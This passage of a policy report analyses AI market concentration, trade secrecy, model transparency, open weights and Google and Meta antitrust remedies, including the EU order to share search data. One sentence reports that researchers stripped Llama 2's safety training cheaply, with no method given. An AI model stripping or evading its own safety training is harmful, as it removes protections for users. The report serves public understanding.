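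AI companies ranked differently in the business market than in the consumer market, though no advertising platform led either. From a survey of American companies in late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some suspicion, but the difference from the consumer market is large.

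Cloud computing fits the Brookings description much better. Synergy Research Group, which estimates market shares from customer spending on rented computing power and related services, put Amazon at 29% of the world market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. Cloud services are concentrated, but much less so than some advertising technology. Those three shares add about 1,400 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, compared with 8,100 for Google's publisher ad server in its own market.

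Cloud revenue is also an imperfect measure of market share in AI. It includes ordinary work such as storing files and running payroll, and it leaves out the computing a company does for itself. Meta has some of the world's largest AI data centres but barely appears in the cloud figures, because it has mostly used those data centres for its own products.

The research group Epoch AI used company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out how many AI chips each designer had supplied, then converted those numbers into a common unit of computing power. In January 2026 it estimated that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the total, and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest. Nvidia's share of sales would be higher, because Google and Amazon have designed chips largely for their own data centres. Nvidia has never run a search engine or a social network, so its position does not come from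 records of what people do online.

Ownership of computing power is the hardest to measure, because companies keep much of it confidential. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found 500 large AI systems in public reports. Companies' share of the computing power in these systems rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States. The researchers estimated that these systems held only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and companies that publicise new data centres may be overrepresented. Even so, a shift of that size suggests that public institutions are losing the means to build or test the largest models independently.

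### Reaching the front without an advertising platform's data

Google and Meta had billions of users and years of searches, clicks and posts. OpenAI had no such data when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and neither did Anthropic when it started, yet both built some of the best AI models in the world. If records of users' behaviour were the main requirement for building a good model, Google and Meta should have led from the beginning. This is a strong reason not to extend the third link from search and advertising to AI without new evidence.

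These companies needed data, but at first they, like Google and Meta, could take most of it from the public web. A newcomer might find that harder now. King and colleagues note that more websites block the software that collects text for training, and that AI companies have begun to pay for licences. Google, for example, reportedly licensed data from the discussion site Reddit. A few rich companies could therefore gain an advantage by licensing data from publishers and forums rather than by tracking their own customers.

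Both companies now have many users of their own. ChatGPT had 700 million in August 2025, so OpenAI, which succeeded without a platform's data, has since acquired a very large store of personal conversations. Its early success doesn't show that a new rival could succeed without such data in 2027.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the benchmark scores of open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

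A three-month lag is very short compared with Google's two-decade lead in search. If conversations with users made models much better, the companies with the most users should be getting further ahead, but on these benchmarks they aren't. A short lag also limits what companies can charge for closed models, since customers who don't need the latest model can download an open one that is only slightly behind.

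Raschka's figure has limits. Benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to score, and may miss what a company learns from users about tone, usefulness or which mistakes annoy people. The gap also varies by task, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. Developers of open models may have trained them partly on the answers of closed models, which could let them benefit indirectly from their rivals' user data. Open-weight models also often come without their training data or code.

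### Dependence on cloud and chip suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic needed the advertising platforms' money and computers, but not their data. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained its early language models. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a week later it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. By then Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google had also invested in Anthropic, and in October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips.

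In November 2025 Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's chips, while Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Some of that investment may return to the two firms as payment for computing power. It also gives them a stake in a company that competes with Microsoft's own AI products.

Marciniak rightly concludes that customers can have several models to choose from even when all of them depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Counting models would then overstate competition. Open-weight models don't fully solve this problem, since they still need servers, and the best American one comes from the largest cloud company.

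The suppliers' power has limits. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it can move some of its work if one supplier raises prices. Cloud companies that have spent heavily on data centres also need large customers to use them. Switching is slower for a small AI company that has written its software for one kind of chip and can't promise billions of dollars to another supplier.

This dependence doesn't come from recording what people do. If a privacy law stopped OpenAI from keeping its users' chats, the company would still need Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres just as much. A customer who chooses Anthropic's chatbot to avoid Google may still have their requests processed on Google's chips.

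## Secret code, closed models and undisclosed training data

Outsiders have to estimate who owns the world's AI chips and guess what a tracking cookie is for, because the companies that know don't publish that information. The fourth step in the argument is that this secrecy protects the largest firms from rivals and from the public. The degree of protection depends on what they keep secret. For example, a company can publish all its code and outsiders may still be unable to explain any decision its software makes.

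### Four things a company can keep secret

Source code is the instructions that programmers write. In machine learning, the code tells a computer how to work out most of the decision rules from training data instead of spelling them out. The computer stores the result as weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Once people use the system, the company can also keep records of what they asked, what the system answered and what happened afterwards.

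| Secret | What an outsider could learn from it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | What kinds of information the system takes in, how training works, and any rules that programmers wrote by hand | How the system treats a particular person, and whether the company really runs this version |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input the outsider tries | Whose data shaped the model, and what filters or instructions the company adds to its product |
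| Training data | Whose work or personal details the company used, and which groups or subjects are missing | What the model learned from the data |
| Records of use | Whom the system affected, how often it was wrong, and whether it treated some groups worse | What caused the errors, and how a new version would behave |

Two lenders can run identical code and make different decisions about the same applicant, so reading only the code would not reveal the difference. Suppose the code multiplies an applicant's years at her address by one weight and her missed payments by another, adds the results, and approves anyone who scores above zero. The applicant has lived in her flat for three years and missed one payment. The first lender's training data produced weights of 1 and −2, so she scores 1 and gets the loan. The second lender's data produced weights of 0.2 and −2, so she scores −1.4 and is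 refused.

Anyone can read the rule that a model with two weights follows. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and even experts learn more by running it than by looking at them.

In 2023, Twitter published much of the code that chose posts for people's feeds. Readers learned that the ranking formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. But the formula multiplied those weights by predictions of whether a particular user would reply or like, and Twitter did not publish the trained model that made the predictions. So nobody could use the code to work out why a post had reached a particular person.

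### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a 2013 drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, though he denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received his scores from COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS rated him a high risk, which the judge mentioned when sentencing him to six years in prison.

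Loomis could see the information that went into COMPAS and the scores that came out, but not the formula, which COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, treated as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument that this denied him due process, reasoning that he could check the information about himself and that the judge would have given him the same sentence without the scores. The court let judges keep using COMPAS if the score did not decide the sentence and they received a written warning about its limits, including that its formula is secret. A judge who reads that warning still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

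That same year, journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS without seeing its formula. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true when the groups have different rates of rearrest. The public could debate the tool's fairness only because the journalists had records of its use.

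The COMPAS formula may have had little value. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a model using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

A federal judge in Texas took a stricter view of secret scores in 2017. Houston's school district had rated teachers with a private company's software and could dismiss those who scored badly. The judge let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead because they had no way to check their ratings. He noted that the district could fix this without exposing the company's trade secrets if it stopped basing dismissals on secret scores. Any government that buys software has the same option, and so do Wisconsin's courts.

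### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation in the EU

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had judged, using an automated credit assessment, that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it said that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her any more. It had already given her a score, but that score suggested that her credit was very good.

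An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. The customer went back to court, where an expert said the customer needed the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and other people's scores for comparison.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula alone would not meet the court's standard. It might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data about her, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

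Under the ruling, if Dun & Bradstreet thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer should see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. By contrast, the judges in Loomis's case upheld the use of a formula that none of them had seen.

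But the right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and it works for one person at a time. An accurate explanation of one refusal does not show whether the software refuses women more often than men. Enforcing the right is also slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment and the European one, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

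Neither Northpointe nor Dun & Bradstreet is a technology giant. Trade secrecy helps companies of any size avoid scrutiny, so it can weaken public control even in markets that aren't concentrated.

### Trade agreements that restrict demands for source code

Software companies have long worried that a foreign government will require them to hand over their code before they can enter its market, then pass it to a local rival. Trade negotiators responded with clauses that ban such demands. The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extended the ban to algorithms expressed in the code, but let regulators and courts obtain the code and algorithms for a specific investigation or case.

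In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a similar rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and for proposals to protect data flows across borders. It said it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about regulating technology companies. SIIA, a software industry group, joined others in expressing "deep concern and disappointment". The electronic commerce text that WTO negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

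The Trump administration has since returned to the earlier position, mostly through deals with individual countries. CCIA, an industry group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, lists ten binding US agreements concluded by August 2026 in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures. In March 2026, Ecuador accepted a ban on source-code demands, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Ecuador signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

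The text with Malaysia, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), shows how such a clause works. Malaysia may not make American companies provide access to "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The ban binds only Malaysia. It has several exceptions:

- Companies can still agree to share code in commercial contracts.
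- A government can set its own terms when it buys software.
- It can require access to software that runs critical infrastructure.
- It can make a company change its code to comply with the law.
- A regulator or court can require code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or case.
- Financial regulators can take measures to keep banks and payment systems safe.

These exceptions are broad. A Malaysian court system that wanted to buy COMPAS could insist on seeing its formula, and a regulator with a complaint about a hiring tool could demand the tool's code. A law that made every developer hand over its code before selling a product would be much harder to defend under them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes these clauses, says American trade policy targets such rules, which let regulators inspect AI systems before they reach the market.

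The agreement's phrase "other proprietary knowledge" could easily include weights and training data, but the exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in that code. On a literal reading, Malaysia has a clearer right to inspect source code than weights or training data, even though source code reveals the least about an AI system. Malaysia might still successfully argue that an investigation isn't a condition of doing business. But the agreement also leaves the United States free to impose extra tariffs over what it considers unfair trade practices, so a cautious regulator might not try.

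The EU has also signed source-code clauses, including one with Britain, and relies on their exceptions. Its AI Act lets authorities demand the code of a high-risk system if documents and tests are not enough to check that the system complies with the law.

### What AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI companies publish about their main models. It used 100 yes-or-no criteria, of which 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

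According to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only seven of the 23 companies contacted submitted reports. Participation fell from 74% to 30% in a year. The team compiled reports on another six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 2024 partly because the researchers replaced 55 of the criteria and made others stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

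The results for seven of the companies show that they treat the four kinds of secret differently. Each percentage is the share of criteria that a company met.

| Company | Code to train and run the model | Weights | Sources of training data | Size and content of training data | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Meta | No | Yes | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | 17% | 20% | 0% |
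| Google | No | No | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | No | No | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI | No | No | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta and DeepSeek published their models' weights but little about their training data, so others could run the models but not reproduce them. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to name the sources of its licensed data. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so customers can't tell whether a model scored well because it can solve the problems or because the answers were in its training data.

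Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's example only partly supports this. Its model cost about $10 million to build and was not among the most capable, so its methods were worth less to a rival than OpenAI's. IBM also sells to businesses, which can ask hard questions before they sign a contract. IBM shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, but a company with a leading model would give up more by doing so.

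The index also measures whether a company publishes an answer, not how useful the answer is. A developer can get credit for saying that it lacks some information and naming the company that has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received full marks for usage data even though its customers hold much of the information about what people do with its model.

The EU has since made some disclosure compulsory. Under the AI Act, companies that release a general-purpose model after 2 August 2025 have to publish a summary of its training data. Those with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and whether the company trained on its users' conversations or data from its other products. King and colleagues had to infer whether Amazon did so.

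The clearest summaries so far add little, because they come from developers who were already open. One covers SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, and another covers Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers had published its weights, data and training code.

Even a complete summary of a closed model's training data would leave large gaps. The template asks most companies to name only the top tenth of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A company that took text from 50 million domains would list 5 million, and a writer couldn't tell whether her article was included. Companies report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). They have to say whether they bought licences, but not what they paid. The Commission could not fine companies for missing or vague summaries until August 2026.

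California has required a similar summary since January 2026. xAI sued the state shortly before the law took effect, arguing that the requirement would take the company's trade secrets without compensation.

### Whether open models weaken large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that publishing models weakens large companies. Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and West helps lead the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in technology. In *Open (For Business)* (2023) and a 2024 article in *Nature*, they point out that companies call a model "open" whether they publish everything or only the weights under a restrictive licence. They also argue that even a complete release leaves people dependent on chips, data centres and skilled labour that few organisations can afford.

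They argue that openness can even help the company that practises it. Meta created PyTorch, free software that many developers use to build AI models. Outsiders improve it without pay, new engineers arrive at Meta already trained in its tools, and Meta can easily adopt what others build with them. Companies can also cite the benefits of open source when they lobby for lighter regulation.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 are needed just to store the model. A university can rent that many chips, but it can't train such a model from scratch.

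Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). People who have a model's weights can adapt it, decide what it should refuse to do, and run it on their own computers. A hospital could use one without sending patients' records to the developer, so the surveillance argument would fail at its first step, even if Nvidia still sold the chips.

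Market data gives some support to the optimists' view. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model costs about 60% as much as the closed leader and that open models are only months behind. Mozilla promotes open software, but its report also shows that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The leading open model, Kimi, comes from a start-up, Moonshot AI, but the cloud provider Alibaba is a major investor in the company.

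Widder and colleagues are right about the hardware, but less convincing on whether openness makes large companies stronger. A business that rents a closed model depends on both the model's developer and a cloud provider. If it switches to an open model, it can change cloud providers and keep the model.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most developers publish and find open models on Hugging Face, a website that also hosts datasets and widely used software. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, a price also given in Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*.

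The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review runs alongside a broader, years-long antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

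According to 鲍's Chinese account of the Reuters story, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. They have also reviewed Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open, and it says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips and cloud services. It expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. The investigation began under President Biden. It is not evidence that Nvidia broke the law.

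Nvidia has a good reason to keep its promise, because it sells chips and free models encourage people to buy them. But it could favour its own hardware without closing anything. Hugging Face's software might work best on Nvidia's chips, or its search page might rank models tuned for them first. Nvidia could also use the site's download records to see which models are gaining users, and on what hardware, before its rivals can.

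Developers could respond by moving, since anyone can copy an open model to another site. But they would also have to persuade their users to follow, which is hard when everybody already uses the old site. The deal therefore supports one claim by Widder and colleagues, that a model can be open while very few companies own the places where people find and run it.

### Reasons for keeping some things secret

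The economic case for secrecy is strongest for weights. A company may spend billions of dollars training a model that a rival could copy in an afternoon. If every developer had to publish its weights immediately, fewer would pay for training. The case is much weaker for a list of data sources, which doesn't let anyone copy the model. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from disclosing their data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. Wanting to avoid a lawsuit is understandable, but the public has no interest in protecting secrecy for that reason.

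Secrecy can also make a system harder to attack or cheat. A spammer who knows exactly how a filter works can write messages that get past it. This matters less in credit scoring, because a borrower who learns that missed payments lower her score may start paying on time. Companies tend to overstate the danger of disclosure. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think that level of disclosure weakens security little or not at all.

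Privacy is the best reason not to publish usage records. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with names replaced by numbers. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, mostly from her searches. Chatbot conversations would be far more revealing. Training data can also contain personal details, and researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from trained models.

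Publishing weights can also make misuse easier. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models with one processor and less than $200. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the risk to measure is how much open weights add to what a person could already do with a search engine or a closed model. That comparison looks less reassuring as open models improve, because each release gives more ability to people whom nobody can monitor. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

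Most of these reasons are arguments against publishing something to the whole world, and have much less force against showing it in confidence to a judge, a regulator or a researcher who is bound to protect it. Inspectors would still need to know that they were seeing the real system. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, suggests that a company publish a short code computed from its program, which would no longer match if anyone changed the program. A court could later check that it had received the right version and run the program again on the same data. In the Austrian case, that would have shown whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation described the score that lost the customer her contract.

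## Antitrust rulings and orders to share data

A court can order a company to disclose its secrets to a judge and, in an antitrust case, to share them with competitors. Authorities in the United States and Europe have both ordered Google to share similar data with competitors, but under different laws. American law allows monopolies, so the government has to prove that a company gained or kept its monopoly by shutting out rivals, and the judge has to fit the remedy to that conduct. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on every gatekeeper, whether or not it has done anything wrong.

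### Google's search monopoly in the United States

In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google handled about 89% of American searches in 2020. It had contracts with Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, mobile carriers and others that made it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. These contracts covered about half of all American searches, and Google paid $26.3 billion for such placement in 2021.

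Mehta accepted much of the argument about data feedback loops. The contracts brought searches to Google, which gave it data and advertising revenue, and the revenue paid for the next contracts. Rivals could not get enough searches to catch up. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, recounts some of the figures from the case. Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and collects as much data in 13 months as Bing would in 17.5 years. Of 3.7 million different phrases people typed into Google or Bing during one week, 93% were typed only into Google and 4% only into Bing.

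Counting distinct phrases overstates the gap for most searches. "Facebook" counts once even if millions of people type it, so the 93% of phrases that only Google saw made up a far smaller share of its traffic. But the small search engine Cliqz fell behind Google on rare phrases, so the count measures the part of the gap that matters most to a new rival.

The ruling supports the claim that data helps a leading firm stay ahead. It gives less support to the claim that data alone made Google the leader, because Mehta also found that Google had built the best search engine, and the illegal part of its advantage came from contracts. Bing would have had more data if it had been the default on more phones.

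In September 2025 Mehta refused the government's two strongest requests, which were to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to stop it from paying for default placement. Google can still pay Apple, but it can't demand exclusivity. Mehta also ordered the company to give "qualified competitors" some of what they had missed:

- Part of its search index, including the addresses of the web pages it has found, when it last visited them and how likely they are to be spam.
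- The user data behind some of its ranking systems. One of these, Glue, uses records of what people typed, which results they saw, and what they clicked or hovered over.
- Search results that a rival can show its own users for up to five years while it builds its own technology.

Google does not have to share its algorithms or its advertising data. It can charge only the marginal cost of providing the index and user data. The government decides which companies qualify, with advice from a committee of technical experts, and those companies must accept security and privacy audits. The order lasts six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government cross-appealed in February, so a higher court could still weaken or strengthen the remedy.

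### How AI changed the search remedy

Witnesses at the 2023 trial did not treat chatbots as a serious threat to Google. By the remedies hearings in spring 2025, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and an Apple executive testified that searches in its Safari browser had recently fallen for the first time. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He thought generative AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

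This made him more cautious about intervening. He did not want to cut off payments that Apple and Mozilla relied on when new competitors might weaken Google anyway. But he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini assistant, so that the company could not repeat with chatbots what it had done in search. He also made AI companies eligible for the shared data.

Google's finances do not yet show the competition that Mehta predicted, though he may prove right. Its advertising revenue grew by about 11% in 2025. Its share of the world's search engine use was still around 90% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, although that measure leaves out questions people now ask chatbots instead. Relying on future competition is also risky because the appeals could take years, and if AI companies need search data to become strong rivals, they need it before the market settles.

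### Google's advertising technology

The second American case concerned the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had broken the law by monopolising the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and by tying the two products together.

A news site that wanted real-time bids from Google's many advertisers had to use Google's exchange, and it got the exchange's full benefit only if it also used Google's ad server. A rival ad server could be better or cheaper and still lose the customer, because it could not offer the same bids. The exchange kept about 20% of each sale, and Google held the fee at that level for years while rivals charged less. Brinkema rejected the government's claims about a third market, for advertisers' buying tools, and found no antitrust violation in Google's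 earlier purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld.

This is the part of Google's business that depends most on third-party tracking, but the violation was mainly about which products worked together. A ban on tracking would not have ended the tie between those products, and a website could still have faced the same 20% fee on advertisements that used no personal data.

The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell the exchange and possibly, later, part of the ad server. Google offered instead to let rival ad servers receive live bids from its exchange and to drop some of the pricing rules that websites disliked. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to break up the business. During closing arguments she had worried that appeals could delay a sale, whereas rules on conduct could start sooner. But such rules leave Google with a reason to favour its own products, and somebody has to detect small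 technical changes that make a rival's product work slightly worse.

### Why the government lost against Meta

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020, alleging that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competing with them. Because the apps were free, the FTC argued that the lack of competition had hurt users through more advertising and weaker privacy rather than higher prices.

James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether it had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as Meta's only large competitor. Boasberg found that this definition no longer described how people used Meta's apps. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their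 time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, which they could also watch on TikTok or YouTube. When one of these four apps was unavailable, many of its users moved to the others.

Meta's market share depends heavily on which apps count as its competitors. In an invented example, people spend 80 minutes a day on Meta's apps, 10 on Snapchat, and 120 on TikTok and YouTube combined. Meta's share of that time is 89% if only Snapchat counts as a competitor, and 38% if TikTok and YouTube do too.

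The FTC appealed in January 2026. If the ruling stands, a company can hold detailed records on most of a country's adults without being a monopolist, because antitrust law measures power over a market, not over people's data. The ruling also complicates Doctorow's argument that monopoly explains heavy tracking, because TikTok competed strongly with Meta for years and both companies kept tracking their users.

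### The search data Google first offered in Europe

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give rival search engines access to data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google must anonymise the personal data and sell it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It opened a licensing programme the day before the duty began to apply in March 2024.

According to PPC Land's account of the Commission's reasoning, the dataset had only one licensee by 2026, which had bought a small sample. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users around the world had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also withheld details about a result unless at least five signed-in users had seen it. By Google's figures, these rules removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches, because popular queries make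 up so much of the traffic.

Google's rule removed most of the rare queries, which were the data a small competitor would have paid for. Rivals therefore got data mainly on popular queries, which they could already answer well.

The data was also old. Google released each quarter's data three months after the quarter ended, so the average record was four and a half months old, which is of little use for a query about last week's election. Rivals received totals rather than individual searches, and location only by country. A company with less than €500 million in European search revenue would have paid about €3.3 million for each full quarter, or €13 million a year. Google also excluded chatbots. Because there were so many problems, the lack of customers does not show which one deterred buyers.

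The Commission had trouble inspecting the system despite having the legal power to do so. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data to test Google's anonymisation method. Google gave it effective access in July, the Commission found inconsistencies, and Google supplied a new version in September. The Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 and issued its order on 16 July, more than two years after the duty began.

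### What rivals will receive under the new order

The Commission replaced the 30-user rule with one that looks at the parts of a query. Suppose that a woman in Lyon types "remove candle wax from velvet sofa", and nobody else has used those exact words in the past year. Google's old rule would have deleted the search. Under the new one, as PPC Land describes it, Google processes the record in several steps:

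1. It deletes her account name, IP address, device identifier and the exact time, but keeps the date.
2. It splits the query into words, and into items such as names, addresses and phone numbers. More than 50 signed-in users must have searched for each one. All the words here are common, so the query survives. If she had added her home address, Google would probably have to drop the whole record.
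3. It removes unusually long queries, roughly the longest 5% of distinct queries in each language.
4. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users with the same location, language and type of device searched that day. If there are too few in her region, Google gives only the country. If there are still too few, it deletes the record.
5. If she then refined her search, for instance by clicking a suggested query, it may link up to three of her queries together.

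The buyer receives a record of the search that shows the results the user saw, their positions on the page, what she clicked, and roughly how long she looked.

| | Google's programme | Order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries removed by the main rule | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual searches, in daily batches |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days |
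| Most precise location | Country | Region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Behaviour | Clicks | Clicks, viewing time, hovering and scrolling |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per 1,000 distinct queries | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |

The 10% to 20% figure includes only what the check on words and other items removes. The length limit and the group rule will remove more, but the dataset should still contain most rare queries, which is the biggest change for a small search engine.

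Google and the Commission also disagreed about data on advertisements. PPC Land gives the example of people who search for "odm", which can refer to hockey or to a kind of manufacturer. If 70% click a hockey advertisement, 10% an ordinary hockey result and 20% a result about manufacturers, a rival that sees only clicks on ordinary results will think most people want manufacturers. Under the Commission's compromise, Google must record that people clicked an advertisement but leave out its web address. The rival will then know that most people clicked an advertisement, but not that it was about hockey.

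The data-sharing order covers searches in Google's AI Overviews, but only the first query of each session in AI Mode. The Commission decided that Gemini is also a way into Google Search, but it left the rules for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. This could become a serious gap if people move from the search page to the assistant.

### Which companies can buy the data, and at what price

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission disagreed, because a chatbot that looks things up has a search component that finds and ranks web pages much as an ordinary search engine does. The language model then writes an answer from those pages.

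Chatbot companies can use the data only for that search component. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* rules out training general-purpose AI models on the data, building advertising profiles, and systematically copying Google's results. OpenAI could use the records to choose better pages for ChatGPT to read, but not to teach its main model how people ask questions.

The Commission claims that data from Google's search engine makes its chatbots better than others at finding web content. If so, this would be a case of an advertising platform's records helping it in AI. The claim is plausible but needs a test like the one Klein and colleagues ran at Cliqz. The same chatbot would search with and without the data, which could also show whether a good language model makes up for missing click data.

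To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google can refuse companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security or data protection risk. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that this leaves Google to make judgements about foreign governments that public authorities normally make. The funding requirement could also exclude a good start-up with little capital. The American order gives the decision to the government, which seems the better arrangement because Google would prefer not to sell the data to anyone.

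Google wanted to charge what the data was worth to the buyer. Its lawyers compared the data to a patent, whose owner can charge for the value of the invention. Rivals replied that the data was a by-product of running a search engine and that Google had already paid to collect it. The Commission mostly agreed with the rivals. Google can recover the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its own cost of capital. It can charge very big customers a larger margin, which would include Microsoft and probably OpenAI.

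A small company's bill will still depend on how many others sign up. In a hypothetical case where preparing the dataset costs €12 million, 12 buyers would pay €1 million each, but three would pay €4 million each. Buyers must also pay for an independent audit before they receive any data, another within six months and one every year after that. They must keep the data in a separate computing environment, where nobody can combine it with other records, and delete it after 13 months.

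### Whether shared searches can stay private

People tell search engines about illnesses, debts and affairs, so an order that weakens Google's power by making it share search data could also expose the people who made the searches. Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, says that sharing these queries without adequate safeguards would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

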